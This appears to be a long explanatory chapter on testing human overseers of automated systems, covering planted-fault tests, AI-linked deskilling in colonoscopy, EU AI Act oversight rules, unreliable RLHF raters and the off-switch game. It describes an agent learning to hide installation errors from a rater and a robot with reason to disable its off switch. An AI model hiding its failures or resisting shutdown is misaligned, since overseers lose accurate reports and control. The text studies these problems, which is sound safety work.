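An audit of procedures doesn't measure how often people catch dangerous requests, though, and Waymo has not published that rate. Checks on a sample of live requests would mostly cover easy ones. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing none. The incentives are also mixed, because scoring people on speed encourages them to hurry, and instant decertification gives them a reason not to report mistakes.

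### Planting faults

A seeded fault is one that somebody plants to see whether the overseer catches it. Suppose the firm with the delivery robots wants to test its overseers this way.

A firm testing its overseers should choose faults from its own incidents and near misses, and from those of other firms. Obvious faults inflate the score, so the set should include silent ones, such as a flooded underpass that the software labels "wet paving". The faults should also vary, because 59 pictures of the same underpass amount to only one fault.

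Next the firm has to hide the faults in ordinary work. The planted picture should arrive through the same screen as real ones, with the same quality, delay and misleading label. The timing should be random and include the end of the shift. The firm must also prevent any robot from acting on the overseer's answer, so that a miss does no harm.

The overseer's workload during a test can also affect the result. The Assembly Committee on Transportation cites a study by Bogg and Birrell in which people supervised automated vehicles best when they had about five. With only three, they tended to mistake normal driving for a problem. An overseer tested with an unusually light load may therefore raise false alarms that they wouldn't raise on a normal day.

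The firm should count a catch only if the overseer takes a suitable action in time. An overseer who sees the water, thinks it odd and does nothing has missed the fault, though the firm should record that they noticed. The firm should also score false alarms on the ordinary work, because an overseer who stops every robot will catch every fault.

### How many faults a test needs

Suppose an overseer catches all of the planted faults. If their true catch rate were p, the chance of catching n faults in a row would be pⁿ. To support a claim that the rate is above 95%, the tester needs enough faults that somebody at exactly 95% would rarely get through without a miss. The usual standard, 95% confidence, puts "rarely" at 5% or less:

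0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

If the overseer catches every problem in a test, the test needs at least 59 problems to show with 95% confidence that the catch rate is above 95%. Showing a catch rate above 99% takes 299. The tester can approximate these numbers by dividing 3 by the miss rate to be ruled out, which gives 60 and 300.

If the overseer misses one fault, the tester needs 93 faults to support the 95% claim, and 124 if the overseer misses two. The firm should set the number before the test, because if it keeps adding faults until the result looks good, it will eventually pass people who should fail.

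The test also fails many good overseers. Someone who really catches 99% of faults has only a 55% chance of catching all 59, so a firm that dismissed everyone who missed one would lose nearly half of its excellent overseers. It could instead use a longer test that allows a few misses.

Small tests give only a rough estimate of how many faults an overseer catches. If an overseer catches 14 of 20 planted faults, the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%. At one planted fault per shift, a test of 59 faults takes about three months, and by then the overseer may have improved or grown careless. Pooling the results of ten overseers shortens the test to about six shifts, but it measures the team's average, which can hide one person who misses half the faults.

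All of this assumes that the planted faults are a fair sample of the real ones and that each is a separate trial.

### Faults nobody thought to plant

That assumption fails for faults the tester didn't imagine. For example, if the planted kinds make up 80% of real faults, and the overseer catches 95% of those but only 30% of the rest, the true catch rate is 82%. Planting more faults of the same kinds would only make the firm more confident in the 95% estimate.

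A firm can check whether its planted faults are too easy by comparing how often the overseer catches them with how often the overseer catches real ones. Suppose an overseer catches 40 of 50 planted faults and 8 real ones over the same period. If real faults are as easy to catch as planted ones, there were about 10 real faults and the overseer missed 2. But if customers later report 12 faults that the overseer missed, the overseer caught only 8 of 20 real faults, or 40%, and the planted faults were much easier to catch than the real ones. Software engineers have used a similar method for decades to estimate how many bugs remain in a program.

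Having outsiders design some of the faults also helps, as does keeping one kind of fault out of all training. The overseer's result on that kind gives some idea of how they would handle a surprise, but an imperfect one, because the test's designers still had to think of the fault.

### Overseers who know about the test

People may look harder when they know that somebody is planting faults, which could partly explain why participants in the coding experiment did better in the second round. A firm that runs a two-week test may therefore overestimate how well its staff catch faults at other times.

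Keeping the whole programme secret would avoid this only until the first person was told off for missing a planted fault. Telling staff that planted faults will keep coming, but not when, is fairer and probably more useful. Any extra care people take then becomes part of the normal arrangement, as long as the firm keeps planting faults.

Overseers may also learn to recognise planted faults. If pictures of planted floods are always slightly sharper than pictures of real ones, overseers can score well by spotting sharp pictures. Worse, somebody who sees a real flood may assume it is another test and respond slowly. The firm should therefore require the same response to every fault, and reveal which ones it planted only afterwards.

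### Detection after routine AI use

A good test result may also go out of date because, as Bainbridge warned, overseers can lose skill once automation does the work that kept them in practice. The best-known measurement of this loss comes from medicine.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors who find adenomas in a larger share of their patients prevent more cancers. AI programs that mark suspicious spots on the screen raise this share in trials. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors perform when the program is off.

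Four Polish centres introduced such a program in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the program's introduction. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

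With the program on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, about three points more than on days without it. Before the program arrived, the same doctors had found them at a higher rate than either. A hospital that compared only AI days with non-AI days would have missed that earlier rate, which is a good reason to measure overseers before introducing the automation.

The design's weakness is that nobody knows how many patients had adenomas. The study measured the share of patients in whom doctors found them, which falls if doctors miss more or if fewer patients have any. The later patients were younger, which would lower the share, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues still found a clear fall after adjusting for age and sex.

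Other changes are harder to allow for. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. The second figure leaves out the first 100 at each centre, so the real increase was probably larger. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that tired or hurried doctors might explain the fall in detection, but the study had no data on how long doctors spent looking.

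The fall was also uneven across doctors and centres. The five women doctors did about a quarter of the examinations but accounted for roughly two-thirds of the drop. Their rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls. Some of this may be regression to the mean, in which people who happened to do unusually well in one period do less well in the next, with or without AI.

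Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits. Budzyń and Romańczyk, quoted by The Hospitalist, said the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior". These explanations are compatible. The remedy depends on the cause, since a doctor who has lost the skill needs practice, while one who has stopped looking carefully may only need a reason to start again.

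*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of the effect and called the study an early signal. A Norwegian trial has since looked for the same effect and did not find it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before AI and 27.2% after its removal. For less experienced doctors, the share was 31.9% before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. After adjustment, the final rate was not clearly different from the rate before AI.

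The two studies conflict less than their conclusions appear to. The uncertainty range for the experienced Norwegian doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The Norwegian study, by Pedersen and colleagues, also counted only larger polyps. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may mostly have missed small ones, which the Norwegian measure would not have counted. The Norwegian trial also had no comparison group, and some of its less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase.

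Together, these findings make a rapid, large loss of skill among experienced doctors look less likely than it did in 2025, but they don't rule out a moderate one. Employers therefore have reason to retest, though retesting has limits. Reliably detecting a fall in catch rate from 90% to 80% takes about 200 planted faults in each round, which is practical for tracking a team's average but not for detecting a modest decline in one overseer.

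### The chain with numbers

The overseer's catch rate is still only part of what decides whether a fault gets corrected. Suppose, as an illustration, that 99% of reports reach the overseer, who notices 70% of the faults in them, judges 85% of those correctly, and gets a command to the robot in time in 90% of the remaining cases. The arrangement corrects

0.99 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.53

or 53% of faults, although no step looks disastrous. The table shows what the firm would gain by improving one step and leaving the others alone.

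| Improvement | Share of faults corrected |
|---|---|
| None | 53.0% |
| Every report arrives | 53.6% |
| Every command arrives in time | 58.9% |
| Every judgement is correct | 62.4% |
| Overseer notices 90% instead of 70% | 68.2% |

A perfect link adds half a percentage point. Firms may well spend their money on one anyway, because network engineers can probably deliver it and buying it is easier than planning how to keep people attentive.

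Each number in the chain has to be conditional on the earlier steps, but numbers from separate tests often aren't. If the firm shows an overseer a picture and asks what is wrong with it, the overseer doesn't have to notice that something is wrong, and may judge more carefully than in the middle of a shift. A link that delivers 99% of all reports may deliver a far smaller share of those sent from underpasses, where the floods are.

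The firm should therefore run some planted faults through the whole arrangement, from the robot's camera to the command that would stop it, and count how many end in a correction. It should also log each step to find where the process failed in the other cases. With 100 planted faults and 53 corrections, the true correction rate is probably between 43% and 63%. That range is narrow enough to show that the arrangement misses many faults, but far too wide to detect the improvement from a better link.

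### A second reviewer

If one overseer misses too much, the obvious remedy is to add another. Let each of two reviewers miss 40% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss the same fault 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. In general, with a miss rate of q and a correlation of ρ between their misses, the share that both miss is

q² + ρq(1 − q)

If the two reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, both reviewers miss 28% of errors. The second reviewer then catches only 30% of what the first one missed, instead of the 60% expected if their misses were independent.

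Two reviewers can miss the same faults without influencing each other, because the same faults are hard for both. Suppose half of the faults are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer misses 5% of the easy ones and 75% of the hard ones. Each reviewer then misses 40% overall, and 28% of all faults get past both, even if the reviewers work separately.

Shared information has the same effect. Two people who read the same summary from an agent will both miss what it leaves out, much as the officers on the Royal Majesty relied on one GPS receiver through eight changes of watch.

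Adding a second reviewer can also make the first less careful, as adding an alarm can. If each expects the other to catch mistakes and their individual miss rates rise to 55%, with the same correlation between their misses, about 43% of faults get past both, slightly more than a single careful reviewer missed.

A second reviewer who works differently from the first is often a better choice than one who is equally good but works the same way. If the first reviewer misses 40% of faults, a second who misses half, independently of the first, reduces the joint misses to 20%. In practice, this means giving the second reviewer different evidence, such as the finished files instead of the log, and hiding the first reviewer's verdict until the second has reached their own. Some correlation will remain. A second reviewer can also add false alarms. If either reviewer can block an action and each wrongly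 blocks 5% of correct ones, together they may block nearly 10%.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires a second reviewer for one use of AI, identifying people at a distance, for instance by matching faces in a crowd against a list. Article 14 forbids the user to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. There are exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. Even when they check separately, two officers who look at the same blurred picture can make the same mistake.

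For high-risk systems in general, Article 14 puts duties on the provider, usually the company that develops the system. It must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
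- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

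Neither article sets a minimum catch rate or requires testing overseers with known faults. A deployer could present certificates as proof of competence, and a regulator could reply that they don't show effective oversight. Technical standards or court decisions may settle what counts as sufficient proof. Until then, a deployer that has measured how well its overseers catch faults is in a stronger position than one that has only trained them.

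These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The two articles don't apply directly to cars, aircraft or ships' equipment, which mostly have their own EU rules.

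### Green's objection

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, thinks that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. He argues from the evidence that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them. In his view, the policies also make faulty or controversial algorithms appear safe, and they let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the staff who use the algorithms.

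He would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all for that decision and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead.

Imperfect oversight is better than none if the agency would use the algorithm anyway. In the illustrative chain, the overseer prevents 53 of every 100 harmful errors. But if the agency adopted the algorithm because of the promise of human oversight, the 47 errors that get through should be compared with the errors staff made before, and they may be more numerous. Green's point about false reassurance therefore still holds.

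The AI Act improves on simply requiring a human to be present, because it also requires that oversight be effective and that overseers know about automation bias. But people often go on trusting machines after a warning, and the Act doesn't say how to prove that oversight is effective. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, argues that the rules should require a demonstrated ability to override the system, which is close to what Green wants.

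Human involvement has purposes besides catching errors. Someone whose benefits an algorithm has stopped may want a person to hear their side. A reviewer who catches few planted faults can still do that, but the low catch rate is a reason not to tell the public that the reviewer makes the algorithm safe.

The main practical difficulty with Green's proposal is gathering enough evidence. A tax office that handles thousands of cases a week can easily hide 59 faults among them, but a small council that uses a system ten times a year can't. The council could test its staff on recorded cases pooled from many councils, but the staff would then know they were being tested.

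## Training AI on feedback from people of unknown reliability

An overseer's answers can affect an AI system long after the decision, because developers also use people's judgements as training data. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people called raters see two responses to the same request and choose the better one. The developer trains a second program, the reward model, to give responses scores that predict the raters' choices, then trains the AI system to produce responses with high scores. A popular simpler method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the system on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Both methods teach the system to produce whatever raters tend to choose.

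### The choice model

If response A has reward rA and response B has reward rB, developers usually assume that a rater prefers A with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−b(rA − rB)))

where b stands for the rater's reliability. A rater with b = 0 might as well toss a coin, and one with a very large b almost always chooses the better response. With b = 1, a rater picks the better response 73% of the time when the rewards differ by 1, and 95% of the time when they differ by 3.

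Comparisons alone reveal only the product of b, the raters' reliability, and the difference in rewards. If people prefer A 73% of the time, they may be careful raters judging a small difference or careless raters judging a large one. Developers need other information to tell these cases apart, but many set b to 1 for everyone.

Suppose that one response is better by 1 and the rater's true b is 1. A majority of five independent answers will favour the worse response about 12% of the time. If three of the five favour it, a developer who assumes b = 1 will think it 73% likely to be the better one, while a developer who assumes b = 5 will be 99% sure of it. Setting b too low, at 0.1, makes too little use of good answers but avoids false confidence, since even five unanimous answers make the chosen response only 62% likely to be better.

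Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found the same asymmetry in simulated navigation tasks, where setting b too high did much more damage than setting it too low. They therefore recommend erring on the low side. A low b still causes trouble when the system chooses what kind of feedback to ask for. In one simulation, people were good at comparisons and bad at demonstrations, and a system that assumed b = 1 for both often asked for the wrong kind.

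The researchers estimated b by giving people a known goal and asking them to answer as if it were their own, which resembles testing an overseer with seeded faults. In a trial with seven people, the estimate helped the system learn from demonstrations, which the researchers had made awkward to give. It made little difference for comparisons, which people got nearly all right. It didn't help with simulated people who were too optimistic about how their actions would turn out, because their mistakes weren't random.

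### Random errors

Raters often disagree with each other. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) cites disagreement rates of 23% to 37% from well-known training projects. Raters also contradict themselves. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. If their preferences hadn't changed and each answer independently matched them with probability p, the two answers would agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². That is 68% when p is 80%, so about one answer in five may have been a mistake. *PORT* (2026) cites estimates that 20% to 40% of the labels in common data sets are wrong.

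Suppose that 30% of answers flip at random. If careful raters would prefer A by 55% to 45%, the flips turn this into 52% to 48%. The lead shrinks from ten points to four, or to 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 40% of its size. The random error in an average falls with the square root of the number of answers, so the developer needs 1/0.4² = 6.25 times as many comparisons to see the smaller lead equally clearly. (If careful raters would be nearly unanimous, the factor is larger.)

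*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of DPO that corrects for a known flip rate, in this case by dividing by 0.4. This restores the lead to its proper size on average but also multiplies the random error by 2.5, so the developer still needs the extra comparisons. At a flip rate of 50%, the divisor is zero and the developer can learn nothing from the comparisons. Below that rate, more data overcomes the random errors, though collecting it is expensive.

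### Errors that point the same way

More data does not help if people consistently prefer what merely looks right. If 60% of people prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy correct one, there is a 17% chance that most of a group of ten raters will choose the correct answer. With 1,000 raters the chance is practically zero, so the larger survey makes the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

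When people review software agents' actions, their mistakes are likely to lean towards approval. In Anthropic's test of approval requests, people let through 86% of the dangerous commands. If a developer trained an agent on such decisions, nearly all the mistakes about dangerous commands would be approvals, and a majority vote among several such overseers would usually approve those commands too.

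Fatigue may also shift many choices in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that the usual method treats disagreement as noise around a stable preference, and that the data typically contain only the request, the two responses and the choice. A developer who also records each rater's identity and the time of each choice can at least check whether choices change late in a shift.

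### Raters who see only part of the work

A careful, consistent rater can still reward the wrong behaviour if they can't see all of the work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of an agent that installs graphics software while the rater sees only a log. The agent can attempt the final installation step normally, skip it, or attempt it with an extra instruction that discards error messages. If the log doesn't mention the step, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure.

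Suppose, using invented numbers, that success is worth 6, skipping the step 0, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −8, and that half of all attempts succeed. Attempting the step normally is then worth 0.5 on average, and attempting it while hiding errors is worth −1. A silent log could mean that the agent skipped the step or that it hid a failure. If the rater thinks that only 10% of silent logs conceal a failure, they will value a silent log at −0.8, and hiding errors will appear to be worth 2.6. Training on this rater's choices teaches the agent to hide its errors. The rater would favor normal attempts only if they thought that more than 62.5% of silent logs concealed a failure.

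Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the agent gains by making people overestimate its work. The agent need not intend to deceive anyone. The opposite failure is overjustification, in which the agent does something wasteful, such as filling the log with unwanted detail, so that people don't underestimate its work. Lang and colleagues prove that if this kind of training favours a behaviour that isn't the best, that behaviour must involve at least one of these two failures. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, so the problem isn't a shortage of data. It also assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees.

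One remedy is to include the rater's limited view in the choice model. Lang and colleagues report that this led to the best behaviour in three of four small simulated cases where ordinary training failed, though one of the three succeeded by luck. In the fourth, the comparisons did not contain enough information to show that hiding errors was bad. The researchers also knew exactly what their simulated rater believed about a silent log, which no developer knows about real people. Showing raters the installed software is more dependable where it is feasible. For example, the person in the earlier study who trusted an agent's log about a pizza order needed to see the cart.

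### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Developers often don't know the right answers, but they can learn something about raters from how often those raters agree with one another. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate observers' error rates without an answer key.

A simple case shows why this is possible. Three raters answer many yes/no questions, and the right answer is "yes" for half of them. Each rater is as accurate on the "yes" questions as on the "no" questions, and the raters' errors are independent. Ana and Ben agree on 74% of the questions, Ana and Cleo on 66%, and Ben and Cleo on 62%.

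Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p and q, they agree with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Let each rater's margin be the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so that an accuracy of 90% gives a margin of 0.8. A little algebra then shows that the product of two raters' margins is twice their agreement rate minus 1:

- Ana × Ben = 2 × 0.74 − 1 = 0.48
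- Ana × Cleo = 2 × 0.66 − 1 = 0.32
- Ben × Cleo = 2 × 0.62 − 1 = 0.24

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the last gives the square of Ana's margin, 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. Her margin is therefore 0.8, Ben's is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6 and Cleo's is 0.32 / 0.8 = 0.4. Their accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70% respectively.

The three raters would agree just as often if they were right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, since people who are usually wrong also agree with each other. So the developer has to assume that the raters are mostly better than chance.

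These accuracies affect how reliable a vote is. If Ana says yes while Ben and Cleo say no, the majority answer is "no", but the odds favor it by only 51 to 49. If all three agree, they are right nearly 99% of the time.

Dawid and Skene's full method handles more raters, more possible answers, and people who make one kind of mistake more than another. It starts with a guess at the right answers, such as the majority vote, and estimates from it how often each rater gives one answer when another is correct. It then uses those estimates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much. Estimating each kind of mistake separately matters for overseers, because someone who approves everything has high overall accuracy when faults are rare.

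### When raters share their errors

The calculation for Ana, Ben and Cleo depends on their errors being independent. Suppose instead that all three judge by appearances, which are misleading on a quarter of the questions. Ana now correctly reports how things look 90% of the time, Ben 80% and Cleo 70%. They agree exactly as often as before, so the method still gives accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. But their true accuracies are only 70%, 65% and 60%, and collecting more answers from them would not reveal this.

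Shared errors can also make the formula rank raters in the wrong order. Suppose that Ana and Ben both copy an agent's summary, which is right 70% of the time, while Cleo checks the files and is right 90% of the time. Ana and Ben always agree, and each agrees with Cleo on 66% of the questions. The formula gives Ana and Ben accuracies of 100% and Cleo 66%. A developer who weighted people by these estimates would ignore Cleo's answers.

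Test questions with known answers can expose both problems. In the example of misleading appearances, Ana would get about 35 of 50 test questions right, while the method predicts 45. But the developer must establish the right answers from evidence that the raters did not use. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human-labelled examples to initialise the Dawid and Skene method when combining the labels of two AI classifiers. With two raters, outside information is needed because a single agreement rate can't determine two accuracies.

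### Training methods that weigh the raters

Recent methods combine this kind of estimate with the training itself. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, repeatedly estimate how likely each answer is to be correct, using the rater's record and the current opinion of the model in training. Suppose the model gives A a 90% chance of being better, and a rater with an estimated reliability of 70% chooses B. The chance that the rater is right is

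0.1 × 0.7 / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 21%

so the training mostly pushes the model towards A. This is useful if the rater misclicked. If the model was wrong, the method discounts the very answer that could have corrected it. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the method might fail with a badly misaligned model. They began with models that already followed instructions well.

They tested the method on MultiPref, a data set with answers from 227 identified raters. For the language model Llama-3-8B, the win rate on a standard benchmark, adjusted for response length, rose from 36.7% to 41.1%. Their largest such gain, from 28.5% to 35.5%, was on data without rater identities. That result depended on their starting assumption of 90% reliability. When they assumed 99%, 75% or 55% instead, the win rate was about 31%, so most of the gain disappeared.

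Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use a method closer to Dawid and Skene's original and give less weight to comparisons on which reliable raters disagree. On MultiPref, with the same language model and benchmark, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. Across all their tests, scores rose in 32 of 36 comparisons, and 15 of those increases were statistically significant. One of the two data sets did not identify raters, so they used each answer's position in the list instead. Some raters got very low reliability scores mainly because they had answered few questions, so an employer should not use such a score to dismiss anyone.

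Both groups used fairly small language models, and their benchmarks use another language model to judge responses. If that model favors the same plausible mistakes as the raters, a higher win rate may partly reflect more convincing mistakes. The gains are reasonable evidence that the methods reduce the effect of inconsistent answers, but don't show that they remove errors most raters share.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, estimate a separate reliability parameter, b, for each rater and allow it to be negative, so the system can learn from someone who is reliably wrong by reversing their answers. With three reliable simulated raters and one who systematically preferred the worse option, the method recovered the right reward in all 200 runs. With one reliable rater and three who were systematically wrong, it failed in every run, because it treated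 the majority as reliable and reversed the answers of the rater who was right.

*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested a systematic error by changing labels so that the data favoured shorter responses. Its method outperformed other robust methods under this bias as well as under randomly flipped labels. This is encouraging, but the researchers had planted the bias and knew the correct labels, whereas a developer whose raters all trust the same misleading log does not.

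### Choosing whom to ask

A developer can send each question to someone suited to answer it, instead of correcting poor answers afterwards. Freedman and colleagues built a system that decides when to ask for help and whom to ask. In 20 simulated problems about recommending research papers to a student, the system could consult three professors, including one who answered at random and one who was almost always right. It learned the student's interests more accurately and earned more reward when it could choose which professor to ask than when the professor was picked at random.

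Asking the most reliable person isn't always best. Someone who never makes a mistake shows which option is better but not by how much. In a choice model with b = 0.3, a rater prefers the better option 71% of the time when the difference is 3 and 89% when it is 7, so how often they make mistakes reveals the size of the difference. Estimating the difference this way takes many answers and works only if the choice model is right. Freedman and colleagues also assume that all raters want the same thing and differ only in how reliably they say so.

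*Routing with Generated Data* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates what different AI models are good at from agreement alone, by grouping questions by type and using votes among the models to find each one's specialities. A similar system for people could send drug questions to a nurse and code to a programmer. It would have the same weakness as all estimates based on agreement, because people who share a misconception about drugs would look like drug experts.

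*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) saves experts' time by sending them only the cases on which AI annotators disagree. The experts' decisions go into written labelling instructions, so each one can guide many later cases. But the experts never see a case that all the annotators get wrong in the same way, so a developer should also send them a random sample of the cases on which the annotators agree. If 2% of those contain a shared error, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one.

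## When a system should follow an overseer who may be wrong

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas. The bus was picking up children on the other side of the road, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

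This preliminary account comes from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the assistant replied, and there was no crash. The account doesn't include the reason for the wrong answer or the car's own estimate of whether the signals were active. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months, so the Board's conclusions may not appear until 2027.

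It isn't clear that the car should have trusted itself. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo acknowledged to the US road-safety regulator that some of its cars had stopped for school buses and then moved off before the signals ended. Waymo said it had finished updating the software on 17 November 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that a year later the regulator opened a query into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified came after that date. The query does not establish that the update failed, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

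### What the assistant's "No" is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car estimates an 80% chance that the signals are active, and that the assistant answers correctly 95% of the time, whichever answer is right. Among 1,000 such buses, 800 are signalling, and the assistant wrongly says "No" for 40 of them. The other 200 are not signalling, and the assistant rightly says "No" for 190. So 40 of the 230 "No" answers are wrong, and after a "No" the car should still estimate a 17% chance that the signals are active.

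If passing a signalling bus counts as a loss of 100 and waiting as a loss of 1, driving on has an expected loss of 17, so the car should stay. It should go only if the remaining chance that the bus is signalling is below 1%, which requires an assistant who is right more than about 99.7% of the time. To show that an assistant is this accurate, a firm would need them to answer nearly 1,200 planted questions without a mistake. The required accuracy is probably higher still, since hitting a child is far more than 100 times as bad as a short wait.

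The car should also stay if the assistant says "Yes", so with these numbers asking was pointless. A "No" from this assistant should get the car moving only if the car's own estimate was between 1% and 16%. Below 1%, the car would have driven on without help.

If a second assistant also said "No" and the two assistants' errors were independent, the chance would fall from 17% to 1.1%, which is almost low enough. But their errors aren't independent, because both are looking at the same blurred picture.

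The car's 80% figure needs checking as much as the assistant's 95%. If only 10% of the buses that the software rates at 80% turn out to be signalling, the chance that a bus is signalling after the assistant answers "No" is about 0.6%, and the car should go. A company that has measured only one of the two figures can't tell whether the car should rely on its software or on the assistant.

### Permission to go and orders to stop

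A mistaken "No" releases a car that was standing still, whereas a mistaken order to stop usually only causes a delay. The car should therefore trust the same assistant more when told to stay. If the car estimates a 0.1% chance that the signals are active, a "Yes" from the assistant raises it to 1.9%, which is enough to make waiting the better choice. But if this car's initial estimate is 20%, it should ignore a "No" and keep waiting.

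Even an unreliable overseer's stop order can be worth obeying. Suppose a car's overseer orders a stop in 60% of dangerous situations and 20% of safe ones. If the car estimates a 0.5% chance of danger before the order, the order raises that estimate to about 1.5%. If a needless stop and a missed danger are as harmful as in the earlier example, the car should stop.

A stop order that the system didn't request also shows that a person has noticed something, perhaps something the system has no category for, whereas an answer to a question covers only what the question mentions. The assistant in Novi answered a question about the bus's signals and may not have considered whether a child was crossing, but the car treated the answer as permission to go.

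A car on a railway crossing or an aircraft in flight can't safely stop where it is, so in those cases a stop order has to put the system into its fallback state.

### The off-switch game

The bus calculation assumes that the system will listen to its overseer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines why a system that pursues a goal would let anyone switch it off. The system usually can't achieve its goal while it is off, so it may have a reason to disable the switch.

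In the game, a robot is considering an action that may be good or bad for a person. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch; switch itself off, which has a value of zero; or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but only the person knows for certain what that is.

A perfectly rational person allows the action if it is good and presses the switch if it is bad, so waiting for that decision keeps all the good outcomes and avoids all the bad ones. Suppose the action has a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of causing harm of 50. Acting at once is worth 9 − 5 = 4 on average, and waiting is worth 9. The robot has a reason to leave the switch working even though it is 90% sure that the action is good.

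This works only because the person's decision gives the robot information about whether the action is good. If the switch were triggered at random, say by lightning, the robot would gain nothing by leaving it exposed. A robot already certain about the action would also gain nothing, since the person could tell it nothing new.

### How human error weakens the reason to defer

Real people sometimes block good actions and allow bad ones. Let c be the overseer's catch rate and f their false alarm rate. In the example, waiting prevents 5c worth of harm on average and loses 9f worth of good, so it beats acting at once if

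5c > 9f

A robot should follow an overseer who is equally accurate about good and bad actions only if that overseer is right more than 64% of the time. This threshold rises with the robot's confidence that the action is good, and is 95% when the robot is 99% sure.

An overseer who approves nearly everything adds little. The people who tested Claude Code's approval requests blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands. Ordinary users block about 3% of all commands. If the testers blocked harmless commands at that same 3% rate, waiting for their decisions would raise the value in this example only from 4 to 4.4.

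Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people mostly err when little is at stake, as in the choice model that developers use for raters. They also assume that the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best choice is then

σ² × (the person's responsiveness) − |μ| × (the chance that the person overrules the robot)

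Responsiveness is how much more likely the person becomes to allow the action as its value rises. The second term is what the robot would lose if someone overruled it that often at random. Waiting pays off when the robot is uncertain and the person's choices depend strongly on the action's real value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to nursery school. The car can determine what it should do but the toddler can't, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

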